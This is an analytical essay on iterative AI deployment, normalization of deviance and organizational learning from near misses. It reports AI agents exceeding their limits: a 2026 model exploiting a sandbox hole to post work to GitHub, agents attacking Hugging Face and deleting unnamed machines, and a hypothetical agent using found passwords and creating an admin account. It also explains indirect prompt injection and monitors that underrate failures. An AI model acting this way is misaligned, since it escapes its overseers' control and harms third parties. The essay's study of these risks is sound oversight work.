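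The public learns less than the authorities do. According to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, developers submit their reports confidentially through a Cal OES portal, and the office's first annual report to the legislature is due on January 1, 2027. OpenAI released GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra after the law took effect and before that date.

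A lawsuit may make more information public. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, alleging that the company publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents but told investigators of more than 80. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* stresses that the claims are untested in court. OpenAI told CBS News that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

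Gradual releases help lawmakers only if the gaps between them are long enough to pass and enforce a law. The lawmakers behind the California, New York and Illinois laws doubt that legislation can keep up. In a joint letter in September, quoted by KTVU, they wrote that AI advances would probably "exceed the current speed of government action". They called on the companies to agree among themselves on a pace of development, with outsiders verifying it.

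### Whether the public is getting used to AI

Repeated failures could also make society less careful through habituation, in which people respond less strongly to something the more they encounter it. If this is happening with AI, we would expect each new failure to cause less alarm than a similar earlier one, and users to check AI's work less often.

General surveys show no such decline in concern. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* reports how US adults feel about the increased use of AI in daily life:

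| Year | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

The one large change in concern came between 2022 and 2023, around the time ChatGPT made AI familiar to the public. Concern has hardly changed since. The 2026 survey was done in June, before the attack on Hugging Face, so it cannot show how people reacted to the attack.

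Gallup's results look more like habituation through 2025, but not in 2026. The share of Americans who believe AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% in 2025 to 27% in 2026, though it was still higher than in 2023 and 2024. Opinion changed most among adults under 30, with the share who think AI does more harm than good rising from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. Concern about jobs also rose over the last year, so these changes may have little to do with AI's failures.

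The public also still wants rules. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that 41% of Americans expected federal AI regulation not to go far enough, while 27% expected it to go too far.

However, people can stay worried and still become careless. The Rutgers survey found that use of AI tools rose by 22 points after November 2024, while concern in Pew's surveys stayed flat. Katherine Ognyanova, one of the Rutgers researchers, said that people adopt AI because it is "useful, convenient or expected of us", despite their concerns about high-stakes decisions. The University of South Carolina's *AI Public Opinion Tracker* describes AI assistants as becoming "invisible co-authors" in communication. People who no longer notice that AI wrote something are unlikely to check it for the errors AI tends to make.

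None of these surveys directly measures habituation to AI failures. A study could do so by showing one group similar AI errors over several months, then comparing how carefully they checked the next answer with how carefully people who had seen no errors did. The surveys are good evidence that Americans have not become relaxed about AI in general, but they do not show whether people still act on their concern when they use AI.

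### The Collingridge dilemma

Even a public that stays alert may learn too late. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, society can change it easily but does not yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

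Iterative deployment is a possible way out of Collingridge's dilemma, because small releases reveal some effects while the developer can still change course. But each release also makes people more dependent on AI. A worker who uses it every day will resist losing it, and a company that has rebuilt its customer service around a model cannot easily switch it off. OpenAI wants this dependence to grow. In its 2025 recommendations, it expected access to advanced AI to become a "foundational utility", like electricity or clean water. Releases therefore help only if society learns about the harms faster than it comes to depend on the product.

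OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* argues that cars became broadly beneficial only because societies built systems around them, such as seatbelts. This is a fair example of adaptation, but it also shows how slowly societies can learn. Seatbelts became standard decades after cars did, and many people died in the meantime.

Ziosi and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma" for lawmakers, who may entrench ineffective policies if they act too early and may leave society exposed to serious risks if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by making companies produce evidence before the state decides on stricter rules, but the law's threshold for incidents limits how much evidence it can produce.

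### The comparison with drug trials

The philosopher Moti Mizrahi objected that the public never agreed to take part in this learning. In a 2023 article in The Hill, *Don’t let tech companies use us as guinea pigs*, he imagined a drug company that sold a medicine with known safety problems and promised to address them through "gradual iterative deployment". Nobody would accept this, he argued, because drug companies must test a product on volunteers who have given informed consent and show that it is safe and effective before selling it for general use. He wanted AI companies to bear the same burden of proof.

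Mizrahi's comparison allows for learning from use. As he points out, researchers continue to study a drug in larger populations after its approval. He objects that AI companies begin with the general public, before they have the evidence that would justify a sale.

Defenders of early release can reply that general-purpose software has no agreed trial endpoint, the outcome a trial measures to decide whether a treatment works. A cancer drug trial might compare how many patients are alive after five years. But people use a chatbot to write software, draft letters and talk about their grief, and no single outcome could show that it is safe for all of these uses. A trial might also take longer than the gap between model releases.

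This reply is a sound objection to a single test for the whole product, but developers can still set endpoints for particular dangers. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation already forecasts rates for 20 kinds of failure, including encouragement of emotional dependence. A developer could set a maximum rate for each kind before release, or give a new feature to informed volunteers and compare them with similar people who don't have it. Altman has accepted part of the principle, writing that OpenAI should err on the side of caution when uncertain and relax constraints "with more evidence".

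The lack of consent is harder to fix, because AI can harm people who never chose to use it. A patient in a drug trial bears most of the risk and can agree to it. Hugging Face had no such choice when OpenAI's agents attacked it, and OpenAI's users could not have consented on its behalf.

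## How a failure without consequences becomes acceptable

The staff who decide on an AI company's next release see far more of a model's failures than the public does, and most of those failures harm nobody. Studying NASA, Vaughan found that people in a similar position can lower their standards while following every procedure. The same could happen at an AI company.

### From one anomaly to a new standard

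Suppose a company is testing a coding agent before release. An engineer asks the agent to update a report, but the agent has no access to a database it needs. It finds a password in a colleague's notes, logs in and finishes the job. This is an anomaly, because the team expected the agent to stop and ask. Nobody loses anything, since the database holds only dummy data.

The team finds a good explanation. The agent had instructions to finish the task, and someone had left the password in a folder it could read. The team moves the password, adds an instruction to ask first, and records the event as low severity. Retraining the model would take weeks, which seems out of proportion to a harmless login. Most competent engineers would probably agree that the anomaly is tolerable.

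Two months later, a newer version of the agent uses a password it was not given to enter a server that customers rely on. The reviewer looks up the earlier case, treats its "low severity" label as a precedent, and applies it again. Over the next year, reviewers give the same label to an agent that uses an employee's account, and then to one that creates an administrator's account for itself. Each case is only a little worse than the last, so the range of tolerated behavior widens without anyone deciding to widen it.

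An engineer asks her company to delay the next release until someone finds out why its agents keep taking access they were not given. Her manager answers that the log lists 40 such cases and no harm, and asks what evidence of danger she has, but she has none. A year earlier, the team would have wanted a reason to believe that such an agent was safe, but now she has to prove that it is dangerous.

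Everyone in this example acted in good faith, and nobody lied or broke a rule. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this kind of drift with the "amoral calculator" model of organizational failure, in which managers knowingly break a safety rule because they expect to benefit. An investigator could see the drift by comparing the latest decision with the team's original expectation that the agent would stop and ask, but would miss it by looking only for a manager who broke a rule.

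Barkett and colleagues describe a similar widening in the design of the Boeing 737 MAX. Its MCAS software, which could push the aircraft's nose down, began as a minor system for rare moments when the nose pitched steeply upward. During development, Boeing gave MCAS more authority and made it rely on a single sensor, and each change was assessed as acceptable. Faulty sensor data later caused MCAS to push down the noses of two aircraft, which crashed in October 2018 and March 2019.

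The manager in the example is right that 40 harmless cases are evidence of safety, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. If each unauthorized login had a 1 in 100 chance of causing serious damage, there would still be about a 67% chance (0.99^40) that 40 in a row caused none. The company would need about 300 harmless cases in a row to be 95% confident that the risk was below 1 in 100. Even that assumes future logins will resemble past ones, which is doubtful if the next agent is more capable and can reach more valuable systems.

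### Experiments on near misses

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure, depending on the version of the story. Participants rated the manager about the same after a near miss as after a success, and both ratings differed significantly from those after a failure. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that organizations lose an opportunity to learn when they do not hold managers accountable for near misses.

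Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether near misses change what people do. In one experiment, their published materials show, everyone received the same data on failures, but only one group also read a paragraph about near misses. Any systematic difference between the groups' choices should therefore come from that paragraph. Across the studies, people with near-miss information tended to choose a riskier option because they felt less at risk.

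Such a choice could have been rational. If a machine has survived several storms, there is some reason to think the next one is less likely to destroy it. Dillon and Tinsley examined this explanation, known as Bayesian updating, and concluded that it did not fully account for the results. Participants felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. If the manager in the example reasons the same way, he could accept that each unauthorized login has a 1 in 100 chance of causing serious damage and still feel comfortable approving the release, so a better estimate might not change his mind.

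A near miss can also make people more careful. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, set out to explain when a near miss leads to complacency and when it leads to action. They studied situations such as an approaching hurricane and an oil rig threatened by a storm. They counted an event as a near miss only if its good outcome depended on chance, which excluded last-minute heroic rescues.

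In *Close encounters*, Dillon explains people's response to a near miss by how they interpret their escape. In one example, a chance pattern of trees saves a house from a mudslide. The owner may conclude that the house is safe where it is, which makes the event a "resilient" near miss, or may think about how close the mud came, which makes it a "vulnerable" one. People who take the first view are less likely to prepare for the next hazard. Dillon believes that the near miss mainly changes how people perceive the danger or its consequences, not how likely they think the event is.

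In a later study, *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, Dillon and Tinsley (2015) presented participants with a hurricane threat and varied what they knew about earlier storms. Those who learned of a near miss without damage were less likely to protect themselves than those who knew of no near miss or of one with obvious harm. The groups did not differ in their general willingness to take risks, but the harmless near miss made people more optimistic, which helped explain their choices. Emphasizing vulnerability therefore seems to remove the complacency a near miss can cause, but may not make people more careful than they would have been without one.

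Expertise does not seem to prevent the effect. Newswise reported that the research behind *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) found it among professional risk experts as well as the general public. In a later article on man-made disasters, Tinsley wrote that dysfunctional leadership can sometimes explain why organizations fail to learn from near misses, but that more basic psychological factors also contribute.

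These experiments have two limits that matter for AI companies. First, many used hypothetical situations, and real experience can have less effect. Dillon describes a study of Hurricane Bertha, which missed South Carolina in 1996 after some residents had evacuated. When Hurricane Fran approached later that year, the unnecessary evacuation played only a minor role in people's decisions about whether to leave. Second, the experiments tested individuals, whereas companies often make release decisions in groups. Dillon says researchers still need to study which view a group adopts when some members see resilience and others see vulnerability.

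### "Caught" and "low severity"

If these findings apply to AI, the wording of an incident report will affect what a company does next. In its report on the login to the customers' server, the company could write that monitoring caught the agent within a minute and that the agent did no damage. It could instead write that the agent had working access to customers' data for a minute, and that monitoring caught it only because an engineer happened to be watching. Both accounts could be accurate. Based on the research, reviewers who read the first would be more willing to approve the next release, because it describes a resilient near miss.

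The label "low severity" may have a similar effect. Reviewers learn from it that the consequences were small, and Dillon thinks the perception of consequences drives people's behavior after a near miss. A company could weaken this effect by recording two ratings, one for the actual harm and one for the worst harm that was reasonably likely. None of these experiments involved reviewers of AI incidents, so the label's effect on them is still a prediction. A company could test it by giving different reviewers different accounts of the same failure.

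A caught failure can be good news if the company has measured how often its monitor catches failures. The result then depends less on luck, and the company can estimate how many failures the monitor missed. Suppose the monitor catches nine failures in ten and staff have recorded 18 catches. The agent has probably failed about 20 times, with about two failures unnoticed. If the next model fails ten times as often, the same monitor will miss about 20. A report that mentions only the catches would make the monitor look more successful than ever, even though it had missed ten times as many failures.

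OpenAI's long-running model of 2026 shows how a safeguard can look stronger than it is. According to the company, the model spent an hour finding a vulnerability in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, so that it could post its work on the public website GitHub. Earlier, less persistent models had given up at the same obstacle. The sandbox had contained them partly because they gave up, but anyone who looked only at those attempts could reasonably have concluded that it worked. Meanwhile, OpenAI was training newer models to persist.

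Zvi Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for taking that model offline, but thought people had become numb to this kind of behavior. He believed that iterative development can work if the developer uses each failure to find the underlying problem, but that only patching one symptom after another will eventually lead to disaster. He thought the underlying problem here was that the model would work around its restrictions to finish a task, and that closing one hole in the sandbox would not change that.

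The near-miss research is another reason to worry about patches, because finding and dealing with a problem encourages staff to think of the system as resilient. A team that has fixed 20 problems may feel safer than one that has fixed two, even if the 20 share a cause that nobody has addressed.

### Reliance on unreliable agents

The same process can affect companies that build products on AI models. In December 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to them in Embrace The Red's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. He used "normalization of deviance" to mean a gradual over-reliance on the outputs of large language models, especially in agents. He argued that these models are unreliable and that system designers should not trust them.

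Rehberger was particularly concerned about indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email or a web page. A company might first require a person to approve every payment its agent proposes. After months without a problem, approval starts to look like a waste of time, so the company drops it for small payments and then for larger ones. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, quotes Rehberger as writing that organizations confuse "the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

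A good record is even weaker evidence that the agent is safe from attacks than that it is safe from accidents. The earlier calculation assumed that every unauthorized login carried the same risk. But attackers choose when to strike, and they have more reason to strike once the agent can move large sums without approval. The company may therefore have had no attacks because its agent was not yet worth attacking, and each safeguard it removes makes the agent a better target.

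Willison had long worried that nobody would care about prompt injection until it caused economic harm that made headlines. But the lack of such an incident could also mean that the danger was smaller than he and Rehberger feared. Rehberger's argument would be much stronger with evidence that companies had relaxed their controls because of a good record, without running new security tests. His essay describes a plausible pattern across the industry but does not measure how common it is.

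### Four pressures on AI companies

Barkett and colleagues identify four mechanisms that cause whole organizations to drift. The first is production pressure, which they see in the competition between AI laboratories and in the rivalry between the United States and China. This pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle and puts the burden of proof on people who want to slow down.

This pressure also makes it more tempting to draw false assurance from prior success. When a model passes its evaluations and causes no incident after release, the company treats the result as proof that both the model and the evaluations were sound. Each release without a catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter standards, even as models become more capable.

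The paper's third mechanism is structural secrecy, in which the division of labor keeps warnings from the people who could act on them, even when nobody is hiding anything. Before the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators had developed informal ways of handling routine anomalies because they could not treat every one as a crisis. Information about them never reached the people with the authority and knowledge to respond. At an AI company, testers might document a dangerous behavior but have no power to delay the release.

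The fourth mechanism is the erosion of independent oversight. Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis for the 737 MAX on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and FAA managers overruled agency engineers who raised concerns. Barkett and colleagues compare this with AI companies that write, carry out and enforce their own safety policies.

The evidence for these mechanisms in AI is uneven. AI companies clearly compete and conduct many of their own safety evaluations. But the paper claims that the burden of proof has already shifted as it did at NASA, and three of the four works it cites for that claim were published in 2018 or earlier, before OpenAI sold access to GPT-3. Those works can explain why competition might shift the burden of proof, but they are too old to be evidence of what companies did later. "Erosion" is also an odd word for weak oversight in a field whose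 governance the paper calls "embryonic", because oversight has to exist before it can erode. Weak oversight is dangerous whether or not it was once stronger, but it is evidence of drift only if it has declined.

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that they have no "smoking gun". They accept that companies learning under difficult conditions could also explain the departures of safety researchers, the revisions of safety policies and the gap between test results and real behavior. They propose to distinguish the two explanations by checking whether companies revise their safety policies after new safety information or after competitive events.

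They also admit that their historical cases cannot show how often drift ends in disaster. They chose thoroughly documented accidents, leaving out organizations that tolerated similar anomalies and never had an accident. Without those organizations, nobody can calculate how dangerous the four mechanisms are.

AI companies have large safety teams and discuss these risks openly, which makes them more aware of the danger than NASA or Boeing were at a comparable stage. The authors think awareness will not help if the organization's structure stays the same, but concede that this is "easier to assert than to verify". AI companies also have a disadvantage, because their developers may struggle to tell an anomaly from normal behavior, whereas shuttle engineers could measure the erosion of an O-ring. A company that cannot agree on what counts as an anomaly will find it hard to notice that it is tolerating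 more of them.

### When tolerating failure is a sound decision

A defender of iterative deployment can reply that every useful system fails sometimes, and that accepting some failures is part of good engineering. Many software teams set an error budget, which is the amount of failure they will accept. A team might aim to keep its service available 99.9% of the time, which allows about 43 minutes of downtime in 30 days. As long as some of that time remains, the team can keep releasing features, even though some will cause outages. When it runs out, the team stops releasing features and works on reliability. A team that tried to prevent every outage would release very little, and its users might hardly notice the added reliability.

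A developer can tolerate a failure without normalizing it. It may sensibly release a chatbot that gives a wrong date once in 10,000 answers, especially if fixing the problem would delay a model that is better in more important ways. Failures become normalized when standards drift and people base what they will accept on what has already happened, instead of setting an error budget before they know what will go wrong.

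Tolerating a failure by choice requires a limit set in advance, a named person responsible for it, and an event that triggers a review. Before its first test, the company in the password example could have written that it would accept at most one unauthorized login per 10,000 agent hours, and only on test systems. It could have put its head of agent safety in charge of the limit and agreed to halt the release for a review if the agent exceeded that rate or entered any customer's system.

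These rules would have changed the outcome. The second incident, on the customers' server, would have triggered a review however the first had been labeled. If the 40 cases in the log had occurred over 200,000 agent hours, the rate would have been one per 5,000 hours, twice the limit. The engineer who asked for a delay would not have needed evidence of danger, because the company would already have agreed to stop at that point.

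The person responsible for the limit also needs enough independence to enforce it. Barkett and colleagues recommend separating the authority to halt a release from the authority to ship it. They argue that each step of a staged release should require positive evidence of safety, and that the company should set enforceable criteria for withdrawing the model. They also recommend a pre-mortem before each release, in which staff imagine that it has failed and work out which decisions could have led to the failure. The exercise forces staff to state risks they would otherwise accept without discussion.

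OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 Sol shows why the limit matters. The company's account of its forecast gives no stopping rate, so an outsider cannot tell whether OpenAI had decided beforehand to accept the model's rate of serious misbehavior or came to accept it after seeing the figures. The omission does not prove that the company's standards had drifted.

Error budgets work best for AI failures that are frequent enough to measure and limited in the harm they can do. One minute of downtime usually does about as much harm as another, but an unauthorized login may expose nothing or every customer's records. When the possible harm varies this much, a developer needs to limit what the agent can access as well as how often it fails.

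A company can also raise its limit whenever the limit gets in the way. Sometimes this is justified, as when new evidence shows that a failure does less harm than the company feared. If the only new fact is that the model has exceeded the limit, raising it formalizes the same drift. Luu (2015), in *Normalization of deviance*, used anecdotes from his own career to argue that the software industry, too, commonly overlooks potential problems and tolerates poor practices.

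Finally, a limit counts only the failures that people report. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014) describes a study of two decades of uncrewed NASA flights. The study found that staff were less likely to report near misses when the agency emphasized safety less. An AI company could therefore stay within its limit because its models had improved, or because its staff no longer thought some failures worth reporting.

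## What rocket launches, airlines and medicine show about learning from failure

The experiments on near misses mostly tested individuals. Organizations can also learn by keeping records, appointing investigators and changing their procedures. Several researchers have therefore studied industries that record their failures, to see whether organizations do better after failing. Iterative deployment depends on organizations improving after failures, especially small ones.

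### Rocket launches

Rocket launches are convenient to study because failures are common and hard to hide. Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to Learn?*, examined more than 4,600 orbital launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which more than 400 failed. They estimated how an organization's earlier successes and failures affected the chance that its next launch would fail. According to *Making the Most of Failure*, a summary of the study in strategy+business, organizations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail in later launches than organizations with no recorded failures, while earlier successes brought no similar improvement.

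The lessons of failure also lasted longer. After a year, organizations retained 89% of what they had learned from failures but only 34% of what they had learned from successes. At those rates, they would retain about 70% of the lessons from failures after three years and about 4% of the lessons from successes. Lessons from failures probably last longer because a failure makes people look for the error, write down what went wrong and decide who must fix it.

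The size of the failure mattered too. In 2002, the space shuttle Atlantis lost a piece of foam insulation during launch but completed its mission, and little investigation followed. A few months later, the same thing happened to Columbia, which broke apart, killing its crew of seven. This time investigators reviewed 30,000 documents, conducted more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes. Desai attributed the difference to NASA having considered the Atlantis flight a success, according to University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010).

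Madsen and Desai found that organizations generally learned little from near misses and small failures. This complicates the case for iterative deployment, which relies on failures being small. Desai advised organizations to study their small failures instead of waiting for large ones, though he did not recommend seeking out failure to learn from it. The study's main weakness is its statistical method, which can indicate learning where none took place.

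### Airline accidents with varied causes

Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, asked which accidents airlines learn most from. They studied 310 US airlines, which had 1,346 accidents and incidents between 1983 and 1997. An accident kills or seriously injures someone or badly damages the aircraft, while an incident is a lesser event that affects safety or could have. They measured each airline's yearly number of accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures and compared this rate with the airline's experience over the previous three years, giving the most recent year the most weight.

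They were mainly interested in how varied the causes were. Using official investigation reports, they sorted the causes into 23 categories, such as pilot error, maintenance error and birds. They calculated −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of causes in category i. An airline scores 0 if all its accidents have the same cause and 1.39 if they have four equally common causes.

Airlines whose past accidents and incidents had more varied causes went on to have fewer of them. A one-standard-deviation increase in variety was associated with 1.66 fewer events per 100,000 departures, compared with an average rate of about 4. Airlines with more past events also tended to improve, but this effect was no longer statistically clear once the researchers accounted for variety across events. Repeating the same kind of failure did not make it rarer, except in accidents with only one cause.

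An airline executive gave Haunschild and Sullivan an example of how varied accidents can help an airline learn. In one accident, a pilot took off without removing ice from the plane. In another, less than a year later, maintenance workers had forgotten to put covers back on the engines, which lost their oil in flight. The airline considered the accidents together, rather than blaming each on carelessness, and found that its emphasis on leaving on time had made both the pilot and the maintenance workers hurry.

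Two of OpenAI's failures in 2026 can be compared in the same way. One agent deleted virtual machines its user hadn't named, and another broke out of its sandbox to post its work. Both agents kept working on a task when they should have stopped. But the obvious patches have nothing in common, so a developer that assigns each case to a different team might never notice the shared problem.

The study does not directly show that airlines with varied accidents investigated them more deeply. Pilot errors became less common after varied accidents, but Haunschild and Sullivan could not tell whether pilots improved or investigators became less ready to blame them.

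The 12 largest airlines were an exception. They did not improve after varied failures of their own, but their rates fell as the whole industry gained experience. Haunschild and Sullivan suggest that large airlines may have better access to information about other airlines' accidents and face more pressure from regulators. General improvements in technology could also explain the result.

### Which near misses led to improvement

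Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*, studied events that could have been worse. They used data on US airlines from 1990 to 2007 (64 airlines, according to Claims Journal's *Airlines Aren’t Learning Enough From Near Misses*, 2016). They compared each airline's safety record with its own record at other times, so that lasting differences between airlines would not distort the result.

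Airlines improved after their own accidents and those of other airlines. They also improved after near misses in which the danger was obvious, such as a fire on board or ice on the wings, but not after near misses without a clear warning, such as a plane rolling on the runway when it should have been stationary.

In Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder*, Madsen explained that airlines learn from a near miss if it is of a recognized type that they know has caused accidents before. Otherwise they may miss the lesson until someone gets hurt. The researchers call the Southwest Flight 1455 accident in March 2000 a clear example of normalization of deviance. The pilots made a steep, fast approach to a short runway at Burbank, California, a kind of approach that had worked before. The plane went through a metal fence at the end of the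 runway, crossed a street and stopped near a gas station.

The study's main weakness is that it relied on an FAA database and the agency's definition of a near miss. *How Airlines Decide What Counts as a Near Miss* (2016) points out that this definition includes bird strikes near airports, which usually do no serious damage. It also reports an expert's objection that airlines and the FAA have a lot of data they do not publish. If many of the events that seemed harmless really were, airlines may have had little to learn from them, and we should not expect their safety to improve afterwards.

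Better data do not remove this difficulty. Georgetown's article describes a month of monitoring at four airports, which recorded how often aircraft on the ground came within three seconds of a possible collision:

| Airport | Near-collisions | Aircraft interactions | Near-collisions per 100,000 interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 21 | 253,360 | 8.3 |
| New York (JFK) | 8 | 148,883 | 5.4 |
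| Minneapolis-St. Paul | 6 | 64,607 | 9.3 |
| Memphis | 5 | 16,433 | 30.4 |

Atlanta had the most near-collisions, but Memphis had by far the highest rate. No two aircraft collided on the taxiways of any of these airports that month. The researchers asked whether frequent close calls mean that an airport is more dangerous or that its staff are better at handling aircraft close together. Answering that would require finding out what prevented each collision. Likewise, judging an AI agent that often comes close to doing damage would require finding out what prevented the damage each time.

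### Medicine and a flaw in the method

Heart surgeons may learn less from their own failures than from other surgeons' failures. In *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure* (2013), KC, Staats and Gino modeled the outcome of each operation using the number of earlier successes and failures. They found that surgeons learned more from their own successes than from their own failures, but more from other surgeons' failures than from other surgeons' successes. It may be easier to see a colleague's mistake than to accept one's own.

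However, a common way of measuring learning from failure is faulty. Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, simulated 1,000 attempts, each with a 1% chance of failure regardless of earlier outcomes, so no learning took place. They then applied the usual method, which predicts each outcome from the total numbers of earlier successes and failures. In one example, each past failure appeared to reduce the chance of another by 3.1 percentage points, and the result was statistically significant.

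To see why, suppose we group the attempts by how many failures came before them. Each group, except perhaps the last, is a run of successes that ends in a failure, because the next attempt belongs to a new group. Within a group, the failure always comes after the largest number of successes, which makes it look as though successes cause failure. But the overall failure rate isn't rising, so the calculation offsets this false effect with another, in which past failures seem to prevent new ones. Running totals also violate the assumptions of standard significance tests, so the tests give false positives too often.

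Bennett and Snyder then examined US liver transplants from 1989 to 2011. They applied the common method to centers that had opened during that period, and each death within a day of surgery seemed to lower the risk of another by about 0.18 percentage points. When they replaced the real outcomes with random ones, the method produced a larger false effect of about 0.35 points. The effect in the real data was therefore not evidence that the centers had learned.

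They also tried a method without this fault, which looked only at the most recent operations. Across about 111,600 transplants, when a patient died within a day, the next patient's risk was about 0.8 percentage points higher, on a base of about 1%. Deaths in the nine transplants before the most recent one generally made no difference. This is evidence against quick learning, but it is weaker evidence about slow learning, because ten transplants took about three months on average and a center might need longer to investigate a death and change its procedures. The data also covered whole centers, so they could not show whether individual surgeons improved.

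The flaw matters most for the launch study, which used running totals of successes and failures and found the pattern that the flaw tends to produce. The study of heart surgeons used similar totals, but the flaw does not easily explain why surgeons seemed to learn more from their own successes, because it makes failures look instructive. Haunschild and Sullivan's result is less vulnerable to the flaw because they counted only the last three years and their main finding concerns the variety of causes, not the number of failures. Bennett and Snyder list all three studies as using similar models, but they did not reanalyze the studies and say their own results do not necessarily refute them.

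The journal that published Bennett and Snyder's paper gave it an award, and the committee said in *Strategy Science Best Paper Award 2026* that qualitative studies are more informative than large statistical ones unless researchers fix this flaw. Those qualitative studies give less reason for hope. Bennett and Snyder quote Tucker and Edmondson (2003), who studied how nurses handled everyday problems and concluded that hospitals were not learning from them. They also quote Edmondson (2011), who asked executives how many failures in their organizations truly deserved blame. The executives usually answered 2% to 5%, but said they treated 70% to 90% as blameworthy. Edmondson concluded that many failures go unreported as a result.

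### The case for small losses

Before any of these studies, Sitkin (1992) argued for a "strategy of small losses" in *Learning through failure*. Success gives people little reason to look for problems, whereas a small loss gets their attention without doing much damage or making them too defensive to learn. OpenAI makes a similar argument for releasing models while mistakes do little harm.

Baumard and Starbuck (2005) explained why this may not happen in *Learning from failures*, a study of a large telecommunications company. Managers tended to attribute large failures to unusual causes outside the company. They treated small ones as proof that the company should have kept to its established beliefs. Neither kind of failure changed those beliefs. A manager at an AI company could do the same by blaming a serious incident on a strange test environment and a minor one on a user's careless instructions.

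Sitkin disagrees with Baumard and Starbuck about what people do with a small failure once they notice it. The launch study and the near-miss study suggest that many organizations do too little. But Haunschild and Sullivan found that airlines could learn from incidents as well as accidents. In their analysis of incidents alone, airlines whose incidents had more varied causes later had fewer incidents. Official reports had already described the causes of these incidents, which may be why such small losses were useful. If so, Sitkin's strategy requires an organization to spend much more on investigating a small failure than the failure cost.

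An organization may not stay careful even after a serious error. *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler, 2015) describes drug makers as swinging between attention to safety and forgetting. If so, a company's response just after an accident is a poor guide to how careful it will be a few years later. When an AI company pauses a release after an incident, it shows that the incident got its attention, but not that it will stay careful.

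The evidence for forgetting and drift also has a weakness. Barkett and colleagues cite a systematic review by Sedlar and colleagues (2023) of 33 studies in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail, which found evidence of normalization in every industry. They infer that normalization is part of how organizations manage risk under competitive pressure. The review is good evidence that normalization occurs outside NASA. But because it draws on cases where researchers already suspected normalization, it cannot show how common normalization is or whether it usually outweighs learning. Studies of famous accidents have the same limitation.

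The airline studies avoid this problem because they did not select airlines for having lowered their standards. These studies suggest that the same industry can learn from some failures while ignoring others.

### Whether AI development meets the conditions for learning

Across these studies, people seem to learn most from small failures when they can see the danger, hear about failures elsewhere, investigate the causes and keep using a similar system. The evidence for these conditions is uneven. The near-miss study compared events with and without visible danger, but none of the studies directly tested whether keeping a similar system helps.

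AI developers often cannot see the danger in a failure. A user notices at once when an agent deletes the wrong machine, but may never learn that it used a password without permission. According to Madsen, airlines learned from near misses in categories that had already caused accidents. Few kinds of AI failure have yet caused a disaster, so a developer with the same habits would treat most of its near misses as harmless.

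Automated monitoring does not fully solve this problem. In OpenAI's test, its monitor detected most serious failures of an unfamiliar kind but often rated their severity too low, much as an airline might record an unusual event without seeing its importance. One remedy would be to replay a harmless failure in a simulation and let the agent continue. If it went on to copy customers' records, reviewers would see a danger that the original report had not shown.

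Developers also hear too little about each other's failures, and even a simple lesson can fail to pass from one company to another. The Space Review describes how a chafed wire destroyed a Delta rocket in 1986. More than 12 years later, another chafed wire briefly cut power to the guidance system of a Titan rocket from a different manufacturer, and the rocket broke up soon after liftoff.

Aviation has institutions that spread such lessons. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents independently of airlines and the FAA, and publishes its findings in full. Barkett and colleagues recommend a similar body for AI, along with anonymous, no-fault reporting modeled on the Aviation Safety Reporting System. AI companies publish some accounts of their failures, including OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack, but a company that writes its own report can decide what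 to leave out. California keeps the reports it receives confidential. If developers resemble the surgeons, this secrecy limits what they learn, because they may learn more from a competitor's failure than from their own.

AI developers have a great advantage over airlines in investigating a failure because they can repeat it. They can restore the files and instructions an agent had, change one of them, and run the agent hundreds of times. An airline can't rerun a crash to see whether a different instruction would have prevented it. A developer could therefore discover which circumstances produce a failure much faster, but may still not know why the model behaves that way.

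This advantage is useful only if someone examines the small failures. According to Risk and Regulation's *The invisible work of risk management*, most flight safety investigators work inside airlines, where one of their main duties is to assess and investigate reports of minor incidents and near misses. OpenAI's staff, by contrast, mainly review the failures its monitor rates as most serious. This is an understandable use of their time, but it leaves out many events an airline would try to learn from. Flagging many failures is not enough either, since repeated failures of one kind generally did not make that kind rarer at the airlines Haunschild and Sullivan studied.

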